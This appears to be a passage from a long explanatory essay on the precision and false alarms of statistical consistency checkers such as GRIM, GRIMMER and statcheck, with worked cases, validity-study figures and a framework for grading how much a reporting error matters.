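The rounding rule matters when a mean falls exactly halfway between two printable values. For example, a total of 13 from eight people gives 1.625. Most people would round this up to 1.63, but R's rounding function chooses the even final digit and gives 1.62. Brown and Heathers accept either value. The 2026 preprint rounds halves up and calls a mean a "borderline failure" if it would pass only when rounded down.

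These two versions of the test give different results for a trial of relaxation for cancer patients. The trial reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 on a self-esteem subscale, with 40 patients in each group. Totals of 227 and 231 give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, so both means pass under Brown and Heathers's rule and fail under the preprint's. R's even-digit rule would give 5.68 and 5.78, so the authors would have had to round both halves down or cut off the third decimal. According to the preprint, a PubPeer commenter called the means impossible, and the article was later retracted after concerns about its data and p-values.

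With 40 people, half of all possible totals give a mean exactly halfway between two two-decimal values. Accepting such means whether they are rounded up or down raises the number of possible two-digit endings from 40 to 60 out of 100. With 28 people, no total gives a mean exactly halfway, so the choice of rounding rule doesn't affect whether 5.19 is possible. Cutting off the extra digits can't produce 5.19 either, because the total would have to lie between 145.32 and 145.60, and there is no whole number in that range.

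Authors can also make a real error by rounding twice. In one of Brown and Heathers's data sets, the statistics program SPSS rounded 8.4448 to 8.445, and the author then rounded this to 8.45 instead of the correct 8.44. That was the only data set in which rounding errors explained an impossible mean.

### The "Smell of Sex" dispute

The number of ratings behind a mean became an issue in a public dispute over *Sexual Chemosignals* (Wisman and Shrira, 2020). The paper reported three experiments in which men smelled sweat from women who were or were not sexually aroused. In each, the men gave the sweat from aroused women a higher mean attractiveness rating.

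Sakaluk (2020), in *Getting Serious About the Assessment and Promotion of Replicable Sexual Science*, criticised the results on several grounds. According to the 2026 preprint, he applied GRIM on the assumption that each man had given one whole-number attractiveness rating, which made several of the means appear impossible.

The check is easy to repeat, because McCarthy, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Broad Agreement, But Notes of Caution*, list the means and sample sizes:

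| Experiment | Number of men | Mean, aroused | Mean, not aroused | GRIM with one rating per man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3.60 | 3.33 | 3.60 fails |
| 2 | 32 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.18 fails |
| 3 | 35 | 3.02 | 2.84 | Both fail |

According to the preprint, the original authors later replied that each attractiveness score combined two or three ratings of a smell, such as its pleasantness and sexiness. The divisor should therefore have been two or three times the number of men. All six means are possible with a divisor of twice the number of men for the first experiment and three times the number for the other two.

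Much of this information was available in the original paper. Wisman and Shrira wrote in their method section that they had averaged two ratings in the first experiment and three in the second. Each man also rated 11 smells per condition in the first experiment and six in the second. Each mean is therefore based on 24 × 2 × 11 = 528 ratings in the first experiment and 32 × 3 × 6 = 576 in the second. GRIM cannot rule out any two-decimal mean of that many ratings, so the flags were false alarms.

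Sakaluk's other criticisms did not depend on GRIM, so the composite scores do not resolve them. In a later article, he counted ten tests he had applied to the paper's main effects. One was to look at the three main p-values, .01, .044 and .054. He found it implausible that all three would be so close to the significance threshold. He had also argued that the samples were very small and the effects too large to be believable.

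McCarthy and colleagues disagreed with part of this. They pointed out that a small sample does not necessarily make a study weak when the same men rate both kinds of sweat. They also found an error in the original paper that GRIM could not have found. Wisman and Shrira appeared to have calculated their effect sizes with a formula for comparing separate groups, which doubled the results. The corrected values were 0.59, 0.39 and 0.35 instead of 1.18, 0.77 and 0.70. These smaller effects were less implausible, which weakened one of Sakaluk's objections.

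McCarthy and colleagues nevertheless found Sakaluk's case persuasive as a whole. They wrote before the original authors had replied, so the "remaining anomalies" that troubled them may have included the impossible means. But they wrote that the other criticisms would be discouraging even if the statistics were internally consistent. Clearing the GRIM flags therefore removed one argument against the paper but did not restore confidence in its main claim.

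### A bug in the GRIMMER software

A program can also raise a false alarm even when all the assumptions hold. scrutiny's developer added a notice to its GRIMMER functions, which check standard deviations, warning that one of their tests "can flag consistent values as inconsistent".

A whole number and its square are either both even or both odd, so the same is true of the sum of a set of whole numbers and the sum of their squares. The faulty test in GRIMMER reconstructs both sums from the reported mean, standard deviation and sample size, and flags the result if one is even and the other odd.

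The guide includes a false alarm of this kind. In one example, scrutiny flags a mean of 8.9 with a standard deviation of 2.81 for 25 people, and gives the even-odd test as the reason. But if ten people score 12, eleven score 6, three score 9 and one scores 10, the mean is 8.92 and the standard deviation is 2.812, which round to the reported values. The other flag in the same example, for a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 2.05, is correct because all three totals compatible with that mean fail the even-odd test.

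The developer wrote that the bug did not affect GRIM or the other two GRIMMER tests, and promised a fix in the next version. Until then, users should display the reason for each flag and treat failures of the even-odd test with care. Anyone with a saved list of GRIMMER flags would need to know which version produced it, because nothing in the flagged papers would explain these false alarms.

### How easily can someone excuse a false mean?

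Having so many possible explanations also creates a risk of excusing means that really are wrong. The figures below come from a simple calculation, not a published study, and are based on the assumption that a false mean is equally likely to end in any two digits.

With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a false mean passes GRIM 28% of the time. If it fails, someone can try a different sample size in case a few answers were missing. Each size near 28 lets through roughly another 28%. If the trials were independent, trying five alternative sizes would excuse

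1 − (1 − 0.28)⁵ ≈ 0.81,

or about 81% of false means.

The trials are not really independent, because the possible endings overlap. For example, a mean can end in .00, .04 or .96 with any sample size from 23 to 28. A direct count avoids this problem. Of the 72 endings that fail with 28 people, each excuse makes the following number possible:

| Excuse | Endings it makes possible | Share of the 72 |
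|---|---|---|
| One answer is missing | 20 | 28% |
| Between one and five answers are missing | 52 | 72% |
| The score averages two questions | 28 | 39% |
| The score averages three questions | 56 | 78% |
| The score averages four or more questions | 72 | 100% |

A three-question scale could produce a mean of 5.19, but it could also produce most false means, so the fit is weak evidence that the study used one. An innocent explanation needs support from the paper, such as a table note about missing answers, smaller degrees of freedom, or a description of the scale in the method section.

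An explanation is also more convincing if it fits several numbers at once. If an exclusion left 27 people in a group, all the group's means must be possible with 27. Three arbitrary means would all pass that test only about 2% of the time. The same reasoning can support GRIM's assumption that the data are whole numbers. Wisman and Shrira report mean ages of 19.64 for 11 women, 21.38 for 24 men, 19.33 for six women and 21.44 for 32 men. All four are possible if the ages were whole numbers. If the ages were decimals, all four means would pass only about once in 2,000 times, so the researchers probably recorded whole years and reported the group sizes correctly.

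The story about flying pigs contains enough information to test possible explanations for the mean of 5.19. Brown and Heathers also give an impossible mean of 3.87 for a control group of 27 people who drank plain water. A three-question scale would explain only 5.19, and a two-question scale would explain only 3.87. A four-question scale would explain both, as it would any other pair of means, but the invented article quotes the only question the students answered, which rules out a longer scale.

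A missing answer doesn't explain the mean either. The article reports the comparison between the groups as t(53). The degrees of freedom for this test are the number of people minus two, so all 55 students must have answered.

In Brown and Heathers's made-up example, someone falsified the results by adding 0.40 to one mean and subtracting 0.40 from the other, which made a nonsignificant difference significant. But an impossible mean isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation. The mean they give as correct for the control group, 4.27 for 27 people, also fails GRIM, presumably because of an oversight.

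## How often is a flag wrong, and why do the estimates disagree?

In the best-known test of statcheck, the program raised 60 flags, of which 43% were wrong by one count and 13% by another. Elsewhere, the share of wrong flags ranges from 15%, in a survey of computer security research, to 86%, in the two papers that Schmidt examined in detail. Some of this spread comes from a dispute over what counts as an error, and some from real differences between papers.

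### The hand-checked sample

Most of the evidence comes from *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies*, the 2017 study by the program's makers. They used a set of test results that people had already checked, which Jelte Wicherts (also an author of the 2017 study) and colleagues had coded by hand in 2011. The set covered 49 articles from two psychology journals. The makers dropped one article that had been retracted for misconduct, which left 48 articles with 1,120 results.

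The coders had included only t, F and χ² tests from the results sections, and only those that the authors reported as significant. Pleunes, who reproduces the study's counts, gives the outcomes for the 685 results that statcheck could read:

| What counts as an error | One-tailed detection | Correct flags | False flags | Missed errors | Correctly passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
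| Any inconsistency | Off (default) | 34 | 26 | 0 | 625 | 57% |
| Any inconsistency | On | 29 | 19 | 5 | 632 | 60% |
| Any inconsistency, strict criteria | Off (default) | 52 | 8 | 0 | 625 | 87% |
| Any inconsistency, strict criteria | On | 47 | 1 | 5 | 632 | 98% |
| Decision errors only | Off (default) | 8 | 6 | 0 | 671 | 57% |
| Decision errors only | On | 7 | 0 | 1 | 677 | 100% |

One-tailed detection is the option that leaves a result unflagged if the article contains a word such as "one-tailed". Switching it on removed 12 flags, of which seven were false alarms and five marked real errors. The option therefore suits someone who mainly wants to avoid false accusations, but not someone who wants to find errors.

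The study's table originally gave five false flags instead of one for the strict criteria with one-tailed detection, which would have put precision at 90%. Pleunes noticed the misprint when he recalculated the percentages, and the table now has the correct number.

The perfect score in the last row comes from only seven flags. Even if they were independent, an exact 95% confidence interval for the precision would run from 59% to 100%. The validity study also could not have counted one type of false alarm. Corrections can push a p-value above .05 and so cause a false report of a decision error, as in Schmidt's example of F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053, but the coders had left out every result reported as nonsignificant.

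### How 57% becomes 87%

The strict criteria change the verdict on 18 of the 60 flags. The program's output stays the same.

Seven of the 18 are results reported as "p = .000". Statistical software prints this when the p-value is below .0005, and some authors copy it into the paper. A p-value can never be exactly zero, and the APA tells authors to write "p < .001" instead. These results are sound under the ordinary criteria, because the true value rounds to .000, but they count as errors under the strict criteria.

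The other 11 used a Huynh-Feldt correction but reported the uncorrected degrees of freedom. This counts as an error under the strict criteria but not under the ordinary ones.

Counting the 18 flags as correct instead of false raises the number of correct flags from 34 to 52 and lowers the number of false ones from 26 to 8. For the 8 flags that remain false, the program had treated one-tailed tests as two-tailed.

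Both sets of criteria are defensible, for different purposes. A copy editor would want to see all 18, since the authors could have written each one more clearly. Someone checking whether the researchers calculated their p-values correctly would regard all 18 as false alarms. A research critic rewarded for these flags would learn to criticize notation, whatever the developer called them.

### High accuracy, modest precision

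Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, reports an overall accuracy between 96.2% and 99.9%. This is correct and compatible with a precision of 57%, because accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, including verdicts that nothing is wrong. Since most results are sound, a program that flags very few of them can have high accuracy even if many of its flags are wrong.

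A useful comparison is an imaginary program that reads the same 685 results and never flags any of them:

| What counts as an error | Real errors | Accuracy of statcheck (default) | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any inconsistency | 34 | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Any inconsistency, strict criteria | 52 | 98.8% | 92.4% |
| Decision errors only | 8 | 99.1% | 98.8% |

A program that never flags anything would be useless, yet by the ordinary criteria it would be only about one percentage point less accurate than statcheck. It would miss all 34 errors, while statcheck found them all but raised 26 false alarms.

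Writing the precision formula in terms of odds shows how much a flag contributes. If α is the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate, then

odds of an error after a flag = odds before the flag × (1 − β) / α.

In the default setting, the false-positive rate (α) was 4.0% and the false-negative rate (β) was zero. A flag was therefore strong evidence of an error, multiplying the odds by 25. But those odds started at 34 to 651, or about 1 to 19, so a flag raised them to only 34 to 26. For 90% of flags to be right with the same share of errors, the program would need a false-positive rate below 0.6%. If the rate stayed at 4%, more than a quarter of all results would have to be wrong to reach that precision.

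Decision errors are the extreme case. Only eight of the 685 results contained one, so even though the program wrongly reported a decision error for fewer than 1% of the others, six of its 14 reports were false.

The base rate can also change over time. Nuijten presents statcheck as a spellchecker, and authors can run it before they submit a paper. Those who do will correct their typos, but they have no reason to change a correctly reported one-tailed test. If authors had fixed half of the 34 real errors in the validity study and changed nothing else, precision would have fallen from 57% to 40%, even though the program was the same and the papers had fewer errors.

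The rates above apply to single results, and a paper contains many. The median article in the large statcheck survey had 11 readable results. With a 4% false-positive rate, a sound article with 11 results would have a 36% chance of at least one false flag if false alarms occurred at random. The true figure is probably lower, because false alarms tend to cluster in papers that use statistical corrections or one-tailed tests. Even so, a developer who labelled a whole paper as flawed after a single flag would mislabel far more than 4% of sound papers.

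### What happens to the results that statcheck can't read

In a November 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt used the validity study's own data to reach a much less favourable verdict. He used the counts with one-tailed detection switched on, which were 29 correct flags and 19 false ones. The resulting precision of 60.4% agrees with the makers' table. He and the makers disagree about the 435 results that the program did not read.

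The makers left these out when they calculated sensitivity, the share of real errors that the program flags. Schmidt counted the errors among them as misses. He estimated their number by assuming that unread results are wrong as often as the others, about 5% of the time, which gives 22 errors. Adding the five errors that statcheck read but passed makes 27 misses, so

sensitivity = 29 / (29 + 27) = 51.8%,

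compared with 85.3% in the validity study. The two figures are easy to reconcile. The program read about 61% of the results and caught about 85% of the errors in those it read, and 61% of 85% is 52%.

Böschen cites a second figure from Schmidt, a φ coefficient of .54. φ is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether a result contains an error and whether the program flags it. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random flags. Without the results that the program failed to read, the same setting would have a φ of .70. Accuracy barely changes when those results are included. It is still about 96% over all 1,120 results if every unread sound result counts as correctly passed.

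Schmidt's 22 is an estimate that could be too high or too low. Authors who depart from the standard format may be more careless, or they may be following a journal's instructions. Pleunes also found faults in the hand-coded file. For a subset of 40 articles, it included 45 results reported without a p-value, so a consistency check could not test them. Leaving these out would raise Schmidt's sensitivity figure by only two or three percentage points.

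Böschen's 2024 report criticises the same weakness more broadly. He fed statcheck 187 short text strings containing made-up results. Besides the misread χ² tests, he lists 21 ways of writing a result that the program does not recognise. It misses a t-test if a semicolon or an effect size comes between the test statistic and the p-value, or if the degrees of freedom are in square brackets. Böschen expects the problem to grow as more journals ask for effect sizes and confidence intervals beside each test. He concludes that nobody should use statcheck to look for irregularities. He also objects that the output leaves out any result the program can't handle, so users are left wondering why it is missing.

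His strings show that these failures exist but not how common they are, because he chose the strings to cover different formats and did not sample them from published papers. In the validity study's two journals, the program failed to read 39% of results.

Statcheck's makers concede much of this in what they have published. In *Statcheck response* (2016), they replied to early critics that they had compared the program with manual checks and had stated its shortcomings in their publications. *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, a manual for the program, warns about corrected results and about one-tailed tests where the effect went in the unexpected direction. The statcheck web app's FAQ limits the accuracy claim to "classifying extracted results as consistent or inconsistent". Neither critic has shown the accuracy figure to be wrong for that narrower task.

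Most of the quarrel is therefore about definitions, although some factual questions remain open:

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is "p = .000" an error? | Definition | Choosing a reporting standard |
| Is it an error to print uncorrected degrees of freedom beside a corrected p-value? | Definition | Choosing a reporting standard |
| Does an error in an unread result count as a miss? | Definition | Deciding whether to evaluate the program's verdicts or its coverage of a paper |
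| How many errors do the 435 unread results contain? | Fact | Counting them in the hand-coded file |
| How often does statcheck misread other statistics as χ² tests in real papers? | Fact | Reading a random sample of χ² flags |
| How many flags do corrections cause? | Fact, once the standard is fixed | Checking flagged results in papers that use corrections |

### The share of flags that corrections cause

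The makers addressed the last question in a second study, with different articles. They looked at papers that used five kinds of statistical correction and counted the inconsistencies associated with each. Pleunes reproduces these numbers too:

| Correction | Inconsistencies associated with it | All inconsistencies | Share | Results read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse-Geisser | 66 | 198 | 33.3% | 1,646 |
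| Huynh-Feldt | 14 | 73 | 19.2% | 769 |
| Bonferroni | 17 | 184 | 9.2% | 1,108 |
| Scheffé | 0 | 135 | 0% | 898 |
| Tukey | 0 | 208 | 0% | 1,185 |
| All five | 97 | 798 | 12.2% | 5,606 |

The numbers support the makers' conclusion that corrections do not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology. Without the 97 inconsistencies, statcheck would still have flagged 12.5% of the results in these papers, more than the 9.7% in the survey of 30,717 articles.

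Pleunes's further inference that most flags must be real errors doesn't follow from the 12.2%. That figure is the share of flags with one kind of innocent explanation, and the other 701 inconsistencies could include one-tailed tests, misreadings and p-values of .000. In the first study, corrections accounted for only 11 of the 26 false alarms under the ordinary criteria. The second study did not sort the remaining flags into right and wrong, so precision can't be calculated from it.

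The rate also varies widely between kinds of paper. The correction accounted for a third of the inconsistencies in the Greenhouse-Geisser papers and none of the 343 in the Tukey and Scheffé papers, so the overall rate of 12.2% depends on how many papers of each kind the researchers happened to include. Greenhouse-Geisser papers supplied about a quarter of the inconsistencies. They might supply most of them in a collection of memory experiments or brain-recording studies, where researchers measure the same people repeatedly, and the overall rate would then move towards 33%. In a collection of one-off questionnaires, it could be close to zero.

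Even an estimate for one type of correction averages over papers that report the corrected degrees of freedom and papers that report the original ones. A developer could measure 80% precision across a training set even if most flags are wrong in some subset of the papers.

### A field with few corrections

Groß (2020), in *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, separately checked statcheck's results on a different kind of paper. He ran it on 114 studies of how people use security technology, including one of his own, which it flagged. He then recomputed the flagged p-values and read the surrounding text for one-tailed tests and corrections. He also compared the unflagged results with the original wording.

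The program raised 34 flags on 252 results. Groß judged 29 to be correct and five to be false, and he found no missed errors. Three false flags came from corrections for multiple comparisons that the papers described, and the other two came from tests that the program misclassified.

| Sample | Flags | Real errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity study, ordinary criteria, default setting | 60 | 34 | 57% |
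| Validity study, strict criteria, default setting | 60 | 52 | 87% |
| Groß, security studies | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| Schmidt's two papers | 35 | 5 | 14% |

Precision was higher in the security studies for at least two reasons. First, errors were more common, making up 11.5% of the results compared with 5.0% in the validity study. This difference alone would bring precision to about 77%, even at the validity study's false-positive rate. Second, the false-positive rate was lower, at 2.2% instead of 4.0%. Groß attributes this to his field, where researchers use simple tests and seldom correct their p-values.

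The estimates also depend on what counts as a false alarm. Groß counted a one-tailed test as the authors' error if the paper did not identify it as one-tailed, and excused a correction for multiple comparisons only if the paper mentioned it. A more lenient judge might have found more than five false alarms.

Only about a third of the papers corrected for multiple comparisons, and Groß suspects that many of the others should have. When he examined nine papers submitted to a 2019 workshop, he found that seven needed such a correction and only two had one. These corrections can cause false flags, so flags may be more reliable in a field partly because its papers leave out corrections they need.

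Groß's figure also covers only a small part of the literature he surveyed, because 86% of the 1,775 tests in those papers lacked the numbers that a consistency check needs.

### The missing figure for GRIM

GRIM has no equivalent of the hand-checked sample. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* collects false alarms but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Brown and Heathers confirmed errors in nine of the 36 articles with apparently impossible means. The share of these articles with a real error could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the other 27 has one, to 100%, if they all do. The nine don't narrow this range by much, because they came from the worst-looking cases. The range is also for articles, not individual flags, and an article with one real error may have several false flags.

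Brown (2017), in *In which science actually self-corrects, for once*, tested 50 means in a well-known 1998 article by Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck on praising children for their intelligence. He found 17 impossible means, even after allowing for measures with two questions. Mueller and Dweck, with a colleague's help, answered every point in a 16-page document. Several inconsistencies had a conclusive explanation, in some cases because the article had described something unclearly or left it out. A few had none, and Mueller and Dweck put them down as probable typos. Brown thought he should perhaps have caught some of the explanations himself. He doesn't give a count for each outcome, and any count would depend on whether a flag caused by an omission in the article is treated as right or wrong.

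Pleunes comes closest to a measured precision. He had a language model collect means and sample sizes from 40 articles, ran GRIM on them, and compared the flags with notes that Brown and Heathers had made on the same articles:

| Articles included | Flags | Also marked by Brown and Heathers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with at least one mean marked as inconsistent | 46 | 20 | 43% |
| The same, plus 16 with testable means but none marked | 104 | 20 | 19% |
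| The same, plus 10 with no testable means | 117 | 20 | 17% |

The share falls from row to row because each added group contains flags but no marked errors. Pleunes used only 10 of that journal's 70 articles without testable means. If the other 60 produced flags at the same rate, the share would drop to about 10%.

These percentages mostly measure how badly the language model chose GRIM's inputs. A careful human user should do much better. The notes are also an imperfect standard. Brown warned Pleunes that he and Heathers had surely missed some inconsistent means and had probably marked a couple of correct ones as inconsistent.

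## Which inconsistencies change a conclusion, and which are slips?

In a decision error, the reported and recomputed p-values fall on opposite sides of .05, so only one of them supports claiming an effect. Many decision errors are still slips, and some errors that change a conclusion are not decision errors. A developer who rewarded a research critic only for decision errors, to make it ignore trivial mistakes, would therefore still reward it for flagging many slips and would not reward it for finding some material flaws.

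### How common are decision errors?

Nuijten and colleagues found 3,581 decision errors in their survey of psychology journals. Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, ran statcheck on articles from 13 linguistics journals and found similar rates:

| | Psychology | Linguistics |
|---|---|---|
| Results that statcheck read | 258,105 | 82,991 |
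| Inconsistencies of any kind | 24,961 (9.7%) | 10,421 (12.6%) |
| Decision errors | 3,581 (1.4%) | 1,226 (1.5%) |
| Articles with at least one inconsistency | 49.6% | 49% |
| Articles with at least one decision error | 12.9% | 12% |

The last two rows leave out articles in which statcheck could not read any results. In psychology, about six out of seven inconsistencies did not change whether the result was significant at the .05 level.

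The share of articles with at least one inconsistency depends heavily on how many tests each article contains. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, that share was 57.6%, the highest of the eight journals in the survey. But its articles averaged 23 tests, and the average share of inconsistent p-values within an article was only 9.0%, one of the lowest. Judging papers by whether they have any flag therefore tends to penalize those that report the most tests.

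Decision errors also tend to favor significance. In psychology, 1.56% of results reported as significant were decision errors, compared with 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. Results reported as significant were also nearly four times as common, so about 86% of all decision errors were claims of significance that the recomputed p-value did not support. In linguistics, the share was 68%.

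Nuijten's team thought this might reflect a bias towards significant results. For example, researchers may check welcome results less carefully, or journals may prefer to publish them. But legitimate methods can also produce an imbalance, because one-tailed tests cause false alarms among results reported as significant, while corrections mostly cause them among results reported as nonsignificant.

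### What authors got wrong

Lakens (2015), in *Checking your Stats, and Some Errors we Make*, used data shared by Nuijten and colleagues to find out what kinds of mistakes caused the inconsistencies. He concluded that by far the most common was writing "<" instead of "=". For example, "F(1, 68) = 4.88, p < .03" is wrong because the p-value is .0305, but statcheck would have passed "p = .03". He also found that most of the differences between reported and recomputed p-values were smaller than .01. Another 1,279 flags, about 5% of the total, came from results reported as "p = .000".

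These mistakes hardly ever matter when the p-value is far from .05, but close to that threshold they produce decision errors. Lakens counted 963 cases in which authors wrote "p < .05" although the recomputed p-value was between .05 and .06. Some of these authors may have rounded .052 to .05 and then used the wrong sign, as others did with .0305.

He was harsher about cases that ordinary rounding cannot explain. In 241 cases, the recomputed p-value was .055 or higher and the authors reported "p < .05". In another 128, it was between .055 and .06, which rounds to .06, but they reported "p = .05". Together these make up about 10% of the decision errors. The 128 count as decision errors because statcheck treats "p = .05" as a claim of significance. Nuijten's team had examined 236 results reported as "p = .05" and found that the authors interpreted 94.3% of them as significant.

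Judging by Lakens's counts, replacing "<" with "=" would not fix most of the decision errors, although he suspected it would fix most of these as well and thought this needed a closer look. The wrong sign can explain a decision error only if the true p-value rounds to .05, and even the wider range from .05 to .06 contains only 963 of the 3,581 decision errors, or 27%. He also listed copying errors and one-tailed tests not reported as such among the causes.

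Lakens estimated that about 350 of the decision errors, "give or take a hundred", were statcheck's mistakes rather than the authors', which is about 10% (range 7% to 13%). The post does not explain the estimate, but it is plausible, since the bug that made statcheck misread results labelled t2 and F2 accounts for about 118 false decision errors alone. The estimate counts undisclosed one-tailed tests as the authors' mistakes, and excusing them would raise the number of false positives.

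### Why crossing .05 is a poor measure of importance

A tiny error can move a p-value across the .05 threshold. A z of 1.97 gives a p-value of .049, and a z of 1.95 gives .051. The two results provide almost the same evidence, but reporting one p-value when the other is correct is a decision error. Readers who found the effect convincing at .049 have little reason to change their minds at .051, although .049 was already weak evidence.

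A large error can leave the p-value on the same side of .05. Suppose a paper reports "z = 2.05, p < .001". The correct p-value is .040, so the evidence is weak rather than strong, yet statcheck reports an ordinary inconsistency because both values are below .05. If this test was one of six comparisons with a Bonferroni threshold of .0083, the result would be significant at the reported p-value but not at the correct one. statcheck would miss that reversal unless the user had changed its default threshold of .05.

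A decision error can also leave the conclusion unchanged, as when an author typed F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03 for an effect that was significant.

Even a wrong p-value may come from a side check, such as a comparison of the groups' ages. Statcheck cannot distinguish these from tests of the main hypothesis. *Statistical reporting errors in economics* (2024), a large survey of economics articles, addresses this by giving a separate figure for articles with at least one strong error in their main tests.

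Etemady and Roettger came closer to measuring importance by comparing the reported p-value with the authors' interpretation in a random sample of 164 decision errors. Nine cases were unclear. In 23 of the other 155, or 15%, the interpretation matched the recomputed p-value, so these errors were probably slips in which the authors mistyped the reported value. For instance, they might have written "p < .05" next to a sentence that correctly described the result as nonsignificant.

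In the remaining 132 cases, or 85%, the authors interpreted the result in line with the reported p-value. Etemady and Roettger call these true decision errors with potential consequences for theory. But the authors' reliance on the reported p-value doesn't show that it was wrong. An author who mistypes an F statistic or runs a legitimate one-tailed test will do the same. The 85% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of true decision errors.

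Together, these figures suggest that roughly 11% of the 24,961 inconsistencies flagged in psychology could reverse a claim. Subtracting Lakens's 350 false positives from the 3,581 decision errors leaves about 3,230. If authors relied on the reported p-value in 85% of those, as they did in linguistics, about 2,750 remain. The true share that overturns a main conclusion is probably lower, because these 2,750 still include mistyped test statistics, peripheral tests and p-values just above .05. But the calculation also leaves out ordinary inconsistencies where the strength of the evidence changes a lot.

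### What happens when researchers go back to the data?

Repeating the analysis is a more direct way to find out whether a conclusion holds. Artner, Verliefde and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Reproducibility of Statistical Results in Psychological Research* for 46 articles published in 2012 in three APA journals. They first identified 232 key statistical claims, to avoid checking peripheral tests. They then recalculated the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value from the original raw data, following each article's method section.

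The reanalysis reproduced 163 of the 232 claims, or 70%. For 18 of those, it had to depart from the analysis that the article described, so the numbers were right but the description was wrong or incomplete. Of the 185 claims that the original authors considered significant, 13 were no longer significant after the reanalysis, which is 7% of the significant claims and about 6% of all claims.

Numbers that nobody could reproduce exactly were therefore far more common than claims that lost their significance. Statcheck also finds about seven times as many inconsistencies as decision errors. In both cases, most discrepancies don't change whether the result is significant.

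But the 7% is also more than four times the 1.56% of significant results that statcheck marks as decision errors. One likely reason is that the raw data reveal mistakes that leave the printed numbers consistent, such as analyzing the wrong group of participants.

The two rates are only roughly comparable because they come from different kinds of samples. statcheck's figure covers every result it could read, while Artner's team chose the key claims. Thirteen is also a small count, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%, even if the claims were independent. The articles' authors were also willing to share their data. An earlier study cited by Nuijten and colleagues found more reporting errors among authors who did not share data on request, so the rate could be higher elsewhere. Some of the 13 may also be less serious than they sound, because a claim can lose its significance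 when its p-value moves only from .049 to .051.

### How auditors decide which errors matter

Financial auditors face a similar problem. Company accounts often contain small errors, and investors need to know about those that could affect their decisions, which auditors call material. Under a 1980 definition from the US accounting standards board, an error is material if correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report.

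Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, accept a percentage threshold as a first step in this judgement, but insist that someone must then look at the circumstances. Their *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejects relying only on the rule of thumb, used by many auditors, that errors below 5% are immaterial. In its example, a company overstates its income by 4%, and its managers conclude that the error doesn't matter because it is below 5%.

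Several circumstances on their list have counterparts in research. A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, much like an error that moves a p-value across .05. It may also be material if it concerns a part of the business that the managers have called important, just as an error in a main hypothesis test matters more than one in a side check. The staff also tell auditors to consider errors together as well as separately. Six small mistakes in a paper could together weaken a conclusion that would survive any one of them.

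The loss-to-profit example partly justifies singling out decision errors. A one-dollar profit and a one-dollar loss are economically almost the same, but investors may treat the two companies differently. Readers, reviewers and journals often treat significant and nonsignificant results differently too, so a change in p from .049 to .051 can affect what happens to a finding even though the evidence has barely changed. The SEC staff add that managers who deliberately misstate a small amount presumably believe investors would care about the difference. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who deliberately reports .056 as "p < .05", although recomputing the p-value can't show whether the error was deliberate.

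The definition also protects readers from too much information. Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* reports a 2024 meeting at which John White, a former SEC official, stressed that the test is whether a reasonable person "would" find the information important. If the test were whether someone "could", companies might have to publish large amounts of trivia to be safe. Similarly, a research critic that listed every inconsistency that could matter to somebody would make its important findings hard to spot.

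### Severity in the ERROR project

Researchers have begun to grade errors in papers by severity. The University of Bern's *ERROR* project, which started in 2024, pays experts to examine influential publications, mainly in psychology, and pays more for more serious errors. The experts report what they find, and the organisers decide how severe any errors are.

The ERROR project grades errors by their effect on the paper. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, larger errors include those that lead to a major correction or a retraction. Malte Elson, who leads the project, writes in *The ERROR project* that he expects most published research to contain errors and that minor ones do not cancel out a paper's contribution. The project's first review supports this view. Russ Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford, found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel. Wessel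 then used a simulation to estimate a 96% chance that his data set still contained at least one error that the review had missed. If almost every paper contains an error, finding one is weak evidence about a paper's quality.

Of the first four reviews, one found an error in the most serious category. *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* examines a paper on racial bias and the use of lethal force by police. The report identifies a "Major Error that affects a core conclusion" and quotes the sentence in the abstract that it calls unsupported. With the sentence quoted, readers can more easily check whether that conclusion depends on the error. The error lay in assumptions behind the analysis, so a program that compares printed numbers would have had no basis for flagging it.

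These four papers can't show how common major errors are, because the project needs authors' permission to review their papers. By August 2024, it had permission to review only 17 of the 134 papers it had selected.

People can also agree that an error is real but disagree about how much it matters. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on national debt that influenced European governments' austerity policies. A graduate student, Thomas Herndon, discovered that a key calculation in their spreadsheet included only 15 of the 20 countries they had meant to use. Elson says that this and two other errors made the conclusions weaker than they first appeared. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but maintained that their overall conclusion was sound.

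### Grading an error

The auditors' definition and the ERROR project's grades suggest four questions to ask about a flag:

1. Did the authors report a wrong number, or does the context explain the mismatch?
2. Does the claim that the number supports survive the correction?
3. Does a main conclusion of the paper depend on that claim?
4. Would the correction change what a reader relying on the paper believes or does?

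A mismatch that the context explains needs no further questions. If the paper did report a wrong number, the answers to the last three questions show whether it is a slip or a material flaw. Three results from earlier examples illustrate this. The analysis of the third assumes that the test was two-tailed and that its test statistic is correct.

| Reported result | What is wrong | Does the claim survive? | Grade |
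|---|---|---|---|
| F(1, 68) = 4.88, p < .03 | "<" should be "=" | Yes, p is .0305 | Slip |
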